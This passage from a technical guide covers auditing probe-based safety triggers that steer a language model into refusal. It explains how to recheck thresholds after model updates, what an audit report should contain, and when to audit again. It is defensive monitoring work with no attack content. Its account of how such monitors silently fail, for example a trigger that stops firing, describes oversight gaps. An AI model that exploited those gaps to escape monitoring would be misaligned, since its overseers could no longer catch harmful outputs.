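An operator can use this idea to check a trigger after a model update without labelling anything new. The operator runs the harmless prompts originally used to set the threshold through the updated model, then calculates the mean and standard deviation of their scores. A normal curve with these values gives an estimated false-positive rate for the old threshold. Shire and Kim's check raises an alarm if this estimate has at least doubled or has fallen by at least half.

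They tested it on 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer from the first group. The table compares it with three other checks.

| Check | Large changes it flagged | Smaller changes it correctly passed |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated false-positive rate | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Direct count of stored prompts above the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| General test for any difference in scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |
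| Drop in AUROC, using Duan's limits | 1.9% | 100% |

Counting the stored prompts above the threshold is simpler than using the normal curve and works about as well. None of the nine updates and datasets behind the main result in this first group included a trigger that had stopped firing, so there is less evidence that either check would catch that fault. Neither check measures recall, so the operator should also run its stored harmful prompts through the updated model.

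If the false-positive rate has moved, the operator can choose a new threshold from the stored harmless prompts' new scores. Across the nine cases in the first group, this returned the average rate to between 0.98% and 1.02%. A single attempt is less exact. With 1,000 prompts, a 1% threshold lies near the tenth-highest score, and the true rate could be from about 0.5% to 1.7%, compared with about 0.7% to 1.3% with 5,000 prompts. The prompts also have to resemble the service's current traffic.

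A new threshold does not always restore recall. After the base-to-instruct update of Mistral 7B, recall with the new threshold was 35.1% on one dataset, down from 39.6% before the update, and 62.6% on the other, down from 71.3%. In the other cases, recall stayed close to its old level or rose. If recall falls too far, the operator has to refit the detector.

Duan recommends a different repair, a learned mapping that converts the new model's hidden states back into the form the old probe was trained on. Judged by AUROC, it repaired all 111 of the damaged probes Duan tried it on. Shire and Kim tested two versions of this repair and found that one left the false-positive rate off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases, and the other did so in 13 of 27. The repair can therefore restore how a detector ranks inputs, but the operator still has to check the threshold.

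### A one-page report

The template below uses the example of a million requests. Where that example gives no figure, the entries are invented.

| Item | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System | Versions of the model, detector and chat template; layer, threshold and intervention | Model 4.1, probe 7, layer 15, threshold 0.60, refusal vector |
| Traffic | Unit, dates and number | Single requests, November 1–7; 1,000,000 |
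| Firing rate | Count and share, overall and by kind of input | 10,490 (1.05%); very long prompts 3.2% |
| Correct firings | Result from labelled firings | 48 of 1,000 (4.8%) |
| Missed cases | Misses and labels in each band; weighted total | 9 of 300, 1 of 600, 0 of 1,100; about 450 |
| Recall on traffic | Estimate and lower limit | About 53%; possibly as low as 15% |
| False-positive rate | Target and measured rate | Target 1.0%; measured 1.0% |
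| Inserted positives | Interventions applied, by route | Typed 100 of 100; uploaded files 97 of 100 |
| Responses | Refusal, evasion, altered content and full answers in each run | Unmodified, repeated unmodified, triggered, always-on and random runs |
| Cost of rarity | Harmless requests newly refused for each harmful one | About 20 |
| Labelling | Who labelled, and how experts checked | Language model; two experts reviewed every miss |
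| Alarm limits | Firing rates that start a new audit | Below 0.5% or above 2% |

The report needs both the target and the measured false-positive rate because they can differ enough to change whether a detector passes. Gao had decided in advance that a useful detector must catch at least 80% of positive cases. On the refusal benchmark, one detector with a nominal false-positive limit of 10% caught 81.3%, but its measured false-positive rate was 11.4%, so it met the recall requirement only by exceeding the limit.

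### When to audit again

| Event | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model weights, including any fine-tuning | Scores of the stored harmless and harmful prompts, then the inserted positives |
| Quantization | The same; serious damage is less likely |
| New chat template, system prompt or tokenizer | The same |
| New detector, threshold or intervention | The whole audit |
| New product, language, tool or maximum prompt length | Shadow run and labelled samples for the new traffic |
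| New policy on what needs the intervention | Labels, calibration and the whole audit |
| A new kind of attack, or an inserted positive that fails | Inserted positives by every route, then labelled samples |
| Firing rate outside its limits | Inserted positives first, then the stored prompts |
| No known change | Labelled samples at fixed intervals, since the traffic may have changed |

Changing only the hardware seems to have little effect on the trigger. When Shire and Kim ran the same Mistral model on two types of GPU, the false-positive rate changed by at most 0.3% of its value. A few inserted positives should be enough to check the trigger after a hardware change.

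The firing rate needs a lower limit as well as an upper one, because users won't complain about a trigger that has stopped firing. The time it takes to notice depends on how often the trigger normally fires. If it normally fires on 1% of requests, 300 in a row without a firing would happen by chance only about 5% of the time. At 0.05%, the same evidence would take about 6,000 requests. That could take weeks on a service with little traffic, and inserting test requests that should fire the trigger would reveal the fault much sooner.
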